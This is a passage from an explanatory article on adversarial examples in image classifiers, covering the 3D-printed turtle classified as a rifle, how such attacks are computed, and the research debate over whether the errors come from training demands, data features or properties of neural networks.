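# Why image classifiers mistake a turtle for a rifle: training demands or properties of neural networks

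## The turtle classified as a rifle, and how an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "turtle", "rifle" or "espresso". The best classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs and do it well on ordinary ones. Since 2013 researchers have known how to make them fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to cause an error, even though people can plainly see what it shows. One of the best known is a toy turtle. In 2017 Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, of MIT and a group named labsix, 3D-printed it with a computed surface pattern, and a leading classifier from Google labelled it a rifle from most angles.

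Researchers still disagree about why such errors occur. Training may require too little of the network, or the errors may be hard to avoid however the network is trained, because of the nature of neural networks or because images have so many pixels.

### Making the turtle

By 2017, attackers had a standard method for fooling a classifier with a digital image. The attacker takes a network whose inner workings are known, picks a target class, and adjusts the pixels to raise the network's probability for that class while keeping the image close to the original. The effect was easily undone. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix's announcement of its own work, includes a picture of a tabby cat altered so that the network classified it as guacamole. After a slight rotation, the network classified it as a tabby cat again. Some researchers concluded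 that adversarial examples were no threat outside the computer, where cameras add noise and nobody controls the angle.

The answer of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, was to put the angles and the noise into the calculation. Let x be the turtle's ordinary colour pattern and x′ the altered one. Let t stand for one way of turning a pattern into a picture: a particular pose, distance, background and lighting. The method, which they named Expectation Over Transformation, looks for the x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

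average over random t of: log P(rifle | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

The first term is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to "rifle" for one rendered view. The second penalises differences from the ordinary turtle in that view, measured as a distance between colours on a scale built to match human perception. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A computer can approach such a pattern in small steps. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendered view is a weighted sum of points on the pattern plus a constant, so the program can calculate how a small change at each point would affect the "rifle" probability. In simulation, it did this for 40 views at a time, averaged the results, adjusted the pattern slightly to raise the average, and drew some fresh poses for the next step. For the printed objects, the program let the turtle rotate freely, varied the background colour,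 scaled the light between half and double its normal strength, and added camera noise and the printer's considerable colour errors.

They printed a turtle and a baseball, and randomly chose "rifle" as the target class for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Then they walked around each object, moved it up and down, and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16, and as a turtle in 2. The attack was weaker on the baseball, which the network classified as espresso in 59 photographs, as another wrong class in 31, and as a baseball in 10.

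The popular version overstates this result. labsix announced a turtle "classified at every viewpoint" as a rifle, and a caption in the paper has the same phrase. Engadget's *MIT students trick an AI into classifying this turtle as a gun* (2017) says the trick works "regardless of the angle of the object", and Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* puts success on the printed objects at nearly 100%. The paper's counts, 82 and 59 photographs out of 100, contradict these claims. Still, the classifier got only two photographs of the turtle right. After "rifle", its most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so the pattern tended to push the picture towards firearms even when it missed the exact target.

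The network does not find turtles and rifles alike, although the title *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* (Vanian, 2017) suggests that it does. It classified the same turtle printed without the pattern as a turtle every time. The experiment also included 200 simulated objects, which paired each of ten shapes with 20 randomly drawn target classes. Without the patterns, the network gave the target class in 0.01% of views, a tenth of what blind guessing among 1,000 classes would produce. With them, it did so in 83.4% of views on average, though the figure varied a good deal from pair to pair. A different draw would have made the turtle register as something else, and in one simulation it was classified as a jigsaw puzzle. The pairing of turtle and rifle is therefore evidence of what an attacker can make a network output, but not of which objects the network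 confuses without interference.

The network in the paper was Inception-v3, which anyone could download and examine, and the method as described depends on that access. Some retellings obscure this advantage. Communications of the ACM, for example, reported that the turtle fooled Cloud Vision, a commercial Google service. Athalye did tell Vanian that similar tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had made errors too.

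### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and every possible image of that size is a point in that space. Inception-v3 takes larger images, 299 pixels on a side, so its space has 268,203 dimensions.

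If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube in this space. Nearly all of them look like static, and photographs occupy a vanishingly small part of the cube. A classifier assigns a class to every point in the cube, including the static. An attack on a picture of a turtle moves it a short distance across a boundary, to a point that the network classifies as "rifle".

Between pixels and answer lies a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score for each class. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, who designed Inception-v3, give the final step in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). If the scores are z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, the probability of class k is

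p(k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

This function, the softmax, makes every score positive and scales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and the ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially with the difference. If "turtle" scores 5 points higher than "rifle", its probability is e⁵, or about 148, times as large. If "rifle" scores 5 points higher, the ratio is reversed. A wrong class can therefore receive a high probability without an enormous change in the scores. The softmax also has no option for "none of these". The probabilities of the 1,000 classes add up to 1 for any image, even static, so the output can indicate doubt only by spreading the probability across many classes.

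### Training and testing

The 1,000 classes come from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that became the standard test of image classifiers. Its organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid people online to check what was in them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). From 2012 the collection held 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a network during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Each photograph has one label. Some classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog and five kinds of turtle. Athalye and colleagues accepted any of the five turtle classes as correct.

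Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a small batch of photographs through the network (32 at a time on each machine for Inception-v3) and calculates a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct labels low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which shows, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. In a method called gradient descent, it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. Inception-v3 went through its training photographs 100 times. Standard training here means adjusting a network to give high probability to the correct label, on average, over a set of labelled images.

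An attacker uses the same method as training but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead, following a gradient that shows how each pixel affects the probability of the target class. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who published an attack of this type in 2013, described it to Communications of the ACM as "fighting machine learning with machine learning."

Researchers check whether a network has learned something beyond its training photographs by testing it on images it has never processed, called the test set. Its clean accuracy is the share of these images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. The copy of Inception-v3 in the turtle experiment had a clean accuracy of 78.0% on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares ordinary networks with specially hardened ones, reports 91.0% for the best ordinary network. These figures are averages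 over photographs that the organisers collected in much the same way as the training set. None of those photographs carries a pattern computed to raise the probability of "rifle", so clean accuracy, however high, doesn't measure how a network classifies images that do.

### How small a change is enough

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected that a tiny change to a photograph would not change a good network's answer, since the object stays the same. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network put x + r in that class. They measured the size of r by the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 150,528 numbers. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so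 they approximated it.

For every network and image they tried, the researchers found an altered copy that was very hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which image files usually store brightness.

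The direction of an alteration matters as well as its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues compared their alterations with random noise more than fifteen times as strong. The noise made the digits hard for people to read, yet the classifier still got about half of them right, while it got none of the faintly altered ones. In a space of so many dimensions, random steps rarely go in the harmful directions that optimisation reliably finds. The altered digits also fooled other networks to some extent, including networks trained on different digits, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Classifiers with no hidden layers failed after distortions of about the same size, and in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued against readers who thought the weakness was specific to deep networks.

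Most later studies fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make, and count how often attacks within it succeed, instead of searching for the smallest change that succeeds. The size of a change is measured with a norm, commonly L2 or L∞. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An L∞ budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet according to Bunzel, lets the attacker alter all 150,528 numbers at once, but none by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

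The two norms permit different changes. An attacker who changes every number in a 224-pixel image by the full L∞ budget of 4/255 makes a change with an L2 length of about 6.1. An L2 budget of 6.1 would allow that faint change, but it would also allow 37 of the numbers to go from black to full brightness with the rest untouched, which the L∞ budget forbids. Both norms are only stand-ins for what people notice, popular because they are easy to calculate with. A network can withstand one kind of change and fail under another.

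Once a budget is set, researchers can report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which the network classifies every point within the budget correctly. No one can test every point, so researchers instead measure the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attacks they try. Bunzel uses AutoAttack, a widely accepted set of four attack methods. Any error an attack finds is real, but a better attack might find more, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

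Early defences show how much this caution matters. Athalye and colleagues list a dozen proposed defences that looked sound until someone attacked them with better optimisation. Some randomly shifted or rescaled the image before classifying it, and the averaging method used to make the turtle works well against such defences.

### Three kinds of failure

The word "adversarial" covers several kinds of attack, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by how much freedom the attacker has, from making only undetectable changes to a given image to submitting any input at all. It also separates targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong answer, from untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer. The turtle was a targeted attack, which is harder to achieve.

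Three cases should be distinguished when asking what causes these errors. The most studied is the small perturbation, in which a correctly classified image is altered within a stated budget. Most of the mathematics concerns this case because a norm can measure the size of the change precisely. The turtle fits this case only loosely. Vanian reported that people could not see the changes, but "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports that some of its alterations are noticeable, and the simulated objects needed a change per pixel about a hundred times as large as flat images did. The altered turtle is still recognizably a turtle, so Gilmer and colleagues would call the change a content-preserving perturbation.

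An attacker with a free choice of inputs may photograph, draw or compute any image, as long as people agree on what it shows. There is no original image to measure a distance from, and a network whose label never changes within ε of any test photograph could still fail on such an input.

In the remaining case, there is no attacker, but an odd angle or unfamiliar setting can cause errors by itself. The turtle experiment includes some such images almost by accident. The network correctly classified all the photographs taken by hand of the unaltered prints, but its accuracy averaged only 68.8% on unaltered simulated objects turned to arbitrary angles. In four sample views of the unaltered simulated turtle, it gave "turtle" a probability of 97%, 96%, 96% and 20%.

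There are four competing explanations for these mistakes. On the training-demands view, classifiers fail on inputs like the turtle because their training and tests never required them to classify such inputs correctly. A second view attributes the mistakes to the data, which has so many dimensions that any classifier that makes some errors, whether a neural network or not, must have errors close to almost every image. On the network-property view, neural networks are fragile whatever the task because of how they compute or represent what is in an image. The fourth view is that robust networks exist, but ordinary training does not find them with the data and computing power it gets.

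## The view that classifiers do what their training asked

On the training-demands view, standard training explains why the classifier mistakes the turtle for a rifle. The training set contained no turtles with computed patterns, so training never corrected the network for misclassifying one. It also penalized "rifle" no more than any other wrong answer for a turtle.

People made this complaint as soon as the story spread. In *No This Isn't About Knitting* (2017), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a user called scolbath objected that headlines presented the confusion of turtles with guns "as though that was a problem someone had set out to solve." The user guessed that a classifier designed for that one distinction "might be near-impossible to attack adversarially." The user gave no evidence for this, but a later two-class contest tested it.

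### What the loss leaves free

For a single photograph, the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives "turtle" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a turtle, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the network gives the remaining 0.4 to "terrapin", gives it to "rifle" or spreads it over hundreds of classes.

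The gradient also doesn't distinguish between wrong classes that have the same probability. For any wrong class, the loss rises with the class's score at a rate equal to the class's probability. If the classifier gives "rifle" a probability of 0.4, training pushes that score down exactly as hard as it would push down the score for "terrapin" at the same probability.

Networks still make more near misses than chance would produce, because related things tend to look alike. CIFAR-100, a set of small images, sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups, such as trees or fish. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that about 34% of a standard network's mistakes on unaltered images stayed within the right group, against about 5% for a random choice of group. This pattern came from the appearance of the objects. If unrelated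 objects had looked more alike than related ones, nothing in the loss would have discouraged the network from confusing them.

Cross-entropy discourages confident errors. If "turtle" gets a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6, nine times as large as before. But this penalty applies only to photographs in the training set. The usual test, clean accuracy, counts all mistakes equally, however confident or absurd. Since the classifier has to name a class for every image, it gains nothing in that test by expressing doubt.

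The organisers of the ImageNet challenge once scored mistakes by their severity. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stopped because this score ranked the competitors in the same order as plain accuracy did. The score counted a correct answer as zero, so a network could improve it by making fewer mistakes of any kind.

### Penalising distant mistakes

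If this indifference causes the absurd errors, a loss that penalises distant mistakes more heavily should reduce them. Bertinetto and colleagues tried such a loss. They measured the severity of a mistake as the height at which the branches of the right and wrong classes meet in a tree of categories taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Severity is therefore low for confusing two terriers and high for confusing a turtle with a rifle. When they compared well-known ImageNet networks from different years, they found that the error rate had fallen sharply but the severity of the remaining errors had hardly changed.

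One of their two remedies splits the cross-entropy into steps down the tree. Take a tree with two levels, in which "turtle" and "terrapin" belong to "reptile", and "rifle" belongs to "weapon". The probability of "turtle" equals the probability of "reptile" times the probability of "turtle" given "reptile", so the logarithm splits into two terms. If the network gives "turtle" a probability of 0.6 and "terrapin" the remaining 0.4, it has the group right, and the whole loss of 0.51 comes from the lower step. If the 0.4 goes to "rifle" instead, the same loss comes entirely from the upper step. Halving the weight of the lower step therefore reduces the loss for the terrapin mistake to 0.26 and leaves the loss for the rifle mistake at 0.51. The other remedy changes the labels so that the target for a turtle photograph gives some probability to related classes.

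They tested both on a 608-class portion of ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 kinds of organism. The results for the stepwise loss show the pattern:

| Photographs and loss | Error rate | Mean severity of a mistake | Mean severity over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet portion, ordinary cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet portion, mild weighting | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
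| ImageNet portion, strong weighting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| iNaturalist, ordinary cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist, mild weighting | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist, strong weighting | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |

The mild weighting on iNaturalist made mistakes slightly less severe without reducing accuracy. The larger gains overstate the improvement. With strong weighting on the ImageNet portion, the average mistake became 6% less severe, but the network made so many more mistakes that their total severity rose. It could have produced the same figures by keeping all its old mistakes and adding milder ones.

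Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the classes in the tree at random and trained networks on the shuffled version. These networks were much worse at keeping their wrong answers close to the correct ones in that tree. A loss can evidently reinforce similarities visible in the photographs more easily than it can impose arbitrary ones.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Ma and colleagues added one and measured how often an attack could push an image's label out of its group, such as from fish to truck. An attack that counted any wrong answer as a success, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0.01%, but about 25% of the network's answers were still in the right group. When the attack instead targeted every class outside the group in turn, it succeeded on every image tested, even at half the budget.

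Their defence used one network to choose the group and 20 others to choose the class within it. With standard training, an attack on the group-choosing network reduced its accuracy to zero. Only adversarial training, which alters the training images at each step to raise the network's current error as far as the budget allows, gave real resistance. A single network trained this way resisted the strongest cross-group attack on 24.0% of images, and the divided design on 24.4%. With a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, the figures were 28.8% and 28.9%. On 1,000 test images, the divided design therefore gained four images with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES. A loss that also scored the choice of group did no better than ordinary adversarial training, and training specifically against cross-group attacks did slightly worse, at 21.0%.

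Cross-entropy does treat all wrong classes alike, but losses that correct this have done little to prevent absurd errors. With each of these losses, the network was still trained on a particular set of images, and changing the images is what made a difference. The training-demands view is therefore more promising when it focuses on which patterns in the inputs are enough to classify the training photographs correctly, and what happens when someone tampers with those patterns.

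### Shortcuts

Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky. A network that treats blueness as evidence for "plane" will do better on ordinary photographs, so training will strengthen that connection. But the network will make mistakes when a plane stands in a hangar or a dog sits in front of a blue wall. Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this behaviour shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the training photographs, and on test photographs of the same sort, but fails when conditions change. Such a failure isn't a malfunction, because the network has solved the problem it was given, which was different from the one people had in mind.

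People can see a blue sky and guess that a classifier might rely on it. (Classifiers' well-known preference for texture over shape is discussed with the unusual photographs.) Adversarial examples are harder to explain as shortcuts because the alterations often look like faint static. The explanation requires that faint patterns, meaningless to people, also predict the class in ordinary photographs. In 2019, a team at MIT proposed that they do and found a way to test the idea.

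### Features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that really predict the class. Andrew Ilyas and his colleague Logan Engstrom had helped make the turtle.

Their definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

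average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows for each image:

average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the correct class in ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

An invented example shows why training would choose such a feature. Suppose a program takes two measurements of each image, A and B. In class +1, A averages 3 and B averages 0.3, and in class −1 the signs are reversed. B is smaller than A but varies much less within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 3 for A. The rule that makes the fewest errors weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1/3 and B a weight of 30. This rule gets 99.9% of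 unaltered images right. If an attacker moves each image by an L2 distance of 0.5, nearly all of that change goes into B, and accuracy falls to about 6%. A rule that uses A alone gets 84% right without an attack and 80% with one. In terms of the definitions, the attack lowers A's correlation with the label from 0.71 to 0.59, and B's from 0.95 to −0.63.

A standard loss does not favor A, because it measures only how well a feature predicts the label on the training images, and B predicts it better. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the general case for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of data. The distance an image has moved can be measured by the attacker's norm or relative to the natural spread of the data in each direction. The classifier is vulnerable where a step is short by the first measure but long by the second. For a fixed total variance, the harm is smallest when the data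 spread equally in all directions. Training against an attacker blends the two measures, and the classifier comes to rely less on directions like B.

In this example robustness reduces accuracy, but it doesn't always. The same paper describes a simple arrangement of data for which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss produces another that is accurate and fragile. This case supports the training-demands view especially clearly, because a better classifier was available and standard losses did not favor it.

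### Two rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in two ways to test whether real photographs contain features like B. They didn't change the training procedure, so any change in the resulting classifier had to come from the images.

The "robustified" set was meant to keep only robust features. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, and took the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer as a record of the features it used. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels, in 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same list. The result carried the first image's label. The features that the robust network used now matched the label, while anything left over from the random starting image had no connection with it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as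 the guide. They then trained new networks on both sets in the standard way and tested them on the original test images:

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
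| Standard training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on different images, with no attacks during training, had produced a network that resisted about half of the weaker attacks. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so it is unlikely that the images merely encoded the original network's weights. Still, the network trained on the robustified set was far less robust than the one that had guided the set's construction. Its robustness also still depended on a training demand, because the guiding network had first been trained to be robust, and the new network acquired some of that robustness through the images.

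In the more surprising set, every image seemed to have the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 to make a standard network assign it that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a person would see a barely altered dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

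With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%. The network had learned enough from the faint patterns to recognise dogs and ships in ordinary photographs, even though the training images labelled "dog" looked like something else to people.

In this version, the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version guards against this by giving every altered image of one class the label of the next class in the list, so that visible evidence points consistently to the wrong answer. A network that relied on it would learn the shifted labels and get almost every test photograph wrong. The trained network got 43.7%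 right and gave the shifted label for only 16.2%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4%.

The invented example behaves the same way. If we alter an image from class +1 as before and label it −1, its B value falls from 0.3 to about −0.2, which fits the new label, but its A value stays near 3, which still fits the old one. If we do the same to every image in both classes and train on the result, the best rule gives A a weight of −1/3 and B a weight of 20. Every training label was wrong, and the weight on A has the wrong sign, but the rule still classifies about 99% of unaltered images correctly because B varies much less than A.

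*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports a related result for two classes of data drawn from bell-shaped distributions. Training on examples altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker can give perfect accuracy on unaltered ones, even when almost all the training data are in effect mislabelled. The result does not hold on CIFAR-10, and the paper warns against assuming that lessons from such simple data will carry over.

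As a check, Ilyas and colleagues also used a robust network to guide the alterations to the shifted-label set. Such a network should ignore features like B, so the alterations should contain few of them. A network trained on this set learned from what people see, so it got only 5.8% of the test photographs right and gave the shifted label for 65.5%.

If different networks learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of data, an attack on one should often work on another. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits fooled networks trained on different images of digits. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network designs on the shifted-label set. The better a design learned from the set, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled a standard network of that design.

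These experiments show that small alterations designed to fool a standard network can carry information about what ordinary photographs of a class contain, and that another network can learn to recognize the class from that information. They don't show that all adversarial examples work this way. According to a footnote in the paper, vulnerability may have other sources, though the title suggests otherwise.

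### Alterations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that don't contain real features of the target class. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class and may add some of those features. For example, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane might make the picture bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from different random weights. The attack then had to raise the probability of the target class in the original network while keeping the correct class likely in the other ten.

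With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the chosen network on 98.6% of images, but a freshly trained network gave the target class for only 0.8% of them. For ordinary attacks, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then rebuilt the shifted-label training set with the new alterations. The network trained on it got 2.5% of the test photographs right and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. These alterations were specific to one network and contained nothing another network could use.

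In the same test, ordinary alterations gave 23.7% correct answers and 40.4% shifted ones, so the network followed the visible content more often than the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with a smaller L2 budget. Which of the two a network follows more often seems to depend on how the images are altered.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data gave no reason for a classifier to be fragile. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule separates the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after a single pass through them. But once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image. Fitting the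 wrong labels had bent the network's decision boundary close to almost every image.

That result doesn't fit neatly into the four views. The network did what it was trained to do, which included fitting the wrong labels. But its fragility came from how it fit the labels, not from any predictive pattern in the images.

Nakkiran's more basic objection was that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has features that meet it. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on every real image but changes greatly when an image is altered slightly. By the definition, this second function is a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions admit features they did not have in mind, but they reply that such artificial features would not have taught a network to classify ordinary photographs. Their experiments therefore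 support their view better than their definitions do.

The two sides largely agree on the main point. In a reply published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They had claimed that adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were removed. They also noted that Nakkiran's alterations did not fool new networks or teach them anything, as their account of transfer would predict.

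Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They tested successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network against four copies trained from different random weights. If an attack changed the copies' answers about as much as swapping an ordinary image of one class for one of the other would, it had probably used a shared feature. If the answers hardly changed, it had exploited a bug in that one network. With an L∞ budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful attacks changed the copies' answers by less than a tenth as much as such a swap would. The share was about 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for these images. It seems that very faint attacks mostly exploit quirks of one network, while stronger ones nearly always exploit something that its copies share.

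The two kinds also respond to different training methods. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but the shared features were as easy to manipulate as before. After adversarial training, manipulating the shared features took a change about four times as large.

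Under this sorting, a flaw in the network's design would count as a feature of the data, because the copies had the same design and training as the original and would all share the flaw. Attacks also transfer between different designs, which makes such a flaw less likely, but all of those designs are neural networks that learned from labels in much the same way.

### Whether the patterns are real features

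In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the control images from the first experiment, which keep the features that a standard network uses, but with three methods that use no labels. One method teaches a network to match altered versions of the same picture, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted to a network trained by the same method on ordinary images.

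On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, training with labels on these images gave 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, compared with 7% for the matching method and 14% for noise removal. Robustified images gave at least 67% under every method. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the design was the same.

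Li and colleagues concluded that the faint patterns are shortcuts tied to one method of learning, and that a real feature should be useful under any method. Their evidence counts against the idea that these patterns are part of what makes something look like a turtle. It is weaker evidence against the training-demands view. If training rewards only the correct label, we would expect a network to learn patterns that are useful only for predicting labels.

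Later attacks on classifiers trained on robustified data are more troubling for that view. Ilyas and colleagues had taken the robustified set's success as a sign that vulnerability is a property of the data and that standard training does not have to produce it. Li and colleagues trained classifiers with labels on their own robustified version of CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was about 12%, and it was 0.2% with the least robust of the four learning methods. They found that small choices in training, such as how to crop and flip the images, made a large difference.

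Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same mixed result. At 3/255, a network trained on the robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the originals. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also worked on the copies, and the network's features resembled those of a standard network. It had again learned fragile features, this time from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. The researchers had instead expected to find that the robustified set had failed to protect against bugs.

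Their explanation is that features depend both on the images and on how a network processes them to solve the task. A robust feature may combine many fragile ones, which standard training can separate. If so, the original claim was too simple. The images contain patterns that an attacker can reverse, and standard training does not discourage a network from using them, but something about the network or its training also makes it rely on them even when the images offer an alternative. The experiments do not show what that is or whether it is specific to neural networks.

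### How the alignment community reads the dispute

The question matters to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, because it bears on whether training can convey an intention at all. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a classifier to a computer program that has to pass a set of tests. An attack on one network can work on another, which would be odd if the networks were just sloppy programs with bugs wherever the tests don't reach, since different sloppy programs shouldn't share their bugs. On Davis's reading of Ilyas and colleagues, gradient descent is "too smart" and not "too dumb", because it satisfied the tests but people had failed to write tests that captured what they wanted.

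A commenter questioned the premise, noting that different people solving the same programming puzzle often make the same mistake. Nakkiran's results are compatible with both accounts, since there are bugs specific to one network as well as patterns that many networks share.

Davis compares the dispute to a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He thought a powerful enough intelligence could find them, and did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought it more likely that a network needs to be larger and have more data to classify all slightly altered images correctly, and that adversarial training would then work. Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano's view. Davis attributes adversarial examples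 mostly to non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and expects better methods to remedy them, partly because attacks on hardened networks can also change what people see.

If that is right, the remedy is to add requirements to training, but one commenter doubted that this could be enough. The commenter argued that adversarial training makes a network rely less on certain features without correcting whatever led it to them. It also requires someone to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make and the right answer after each one. For small changes to a photograph, people can assume that the label stays the same. In the alignment case that worries Davis, an AI system searches for the action that scores highest by its learned standard, and may find one unlike anything in its training. The commenter saw no obvious way to limit the changes in that case, and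 nobody who could supply reliable labels.

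## The view that any classifier of high-dimensional images must be fragile

Davis blamed adversarial examples partly on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Some researchers go further and argue that if a classifier makes some errors, almost every image must be close to one it gets wrong, so changing the training or replacing the neural network would not help much. Four groups published theorems of this kind in 2018.

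### Why a small share of errors can be close to everything

The effect behind the theorems is easiest to see on a sphere. One example is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. If we call any one direction north, a point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction. About 98% of the sphere lies within a height of 0.042 above or below the equator.

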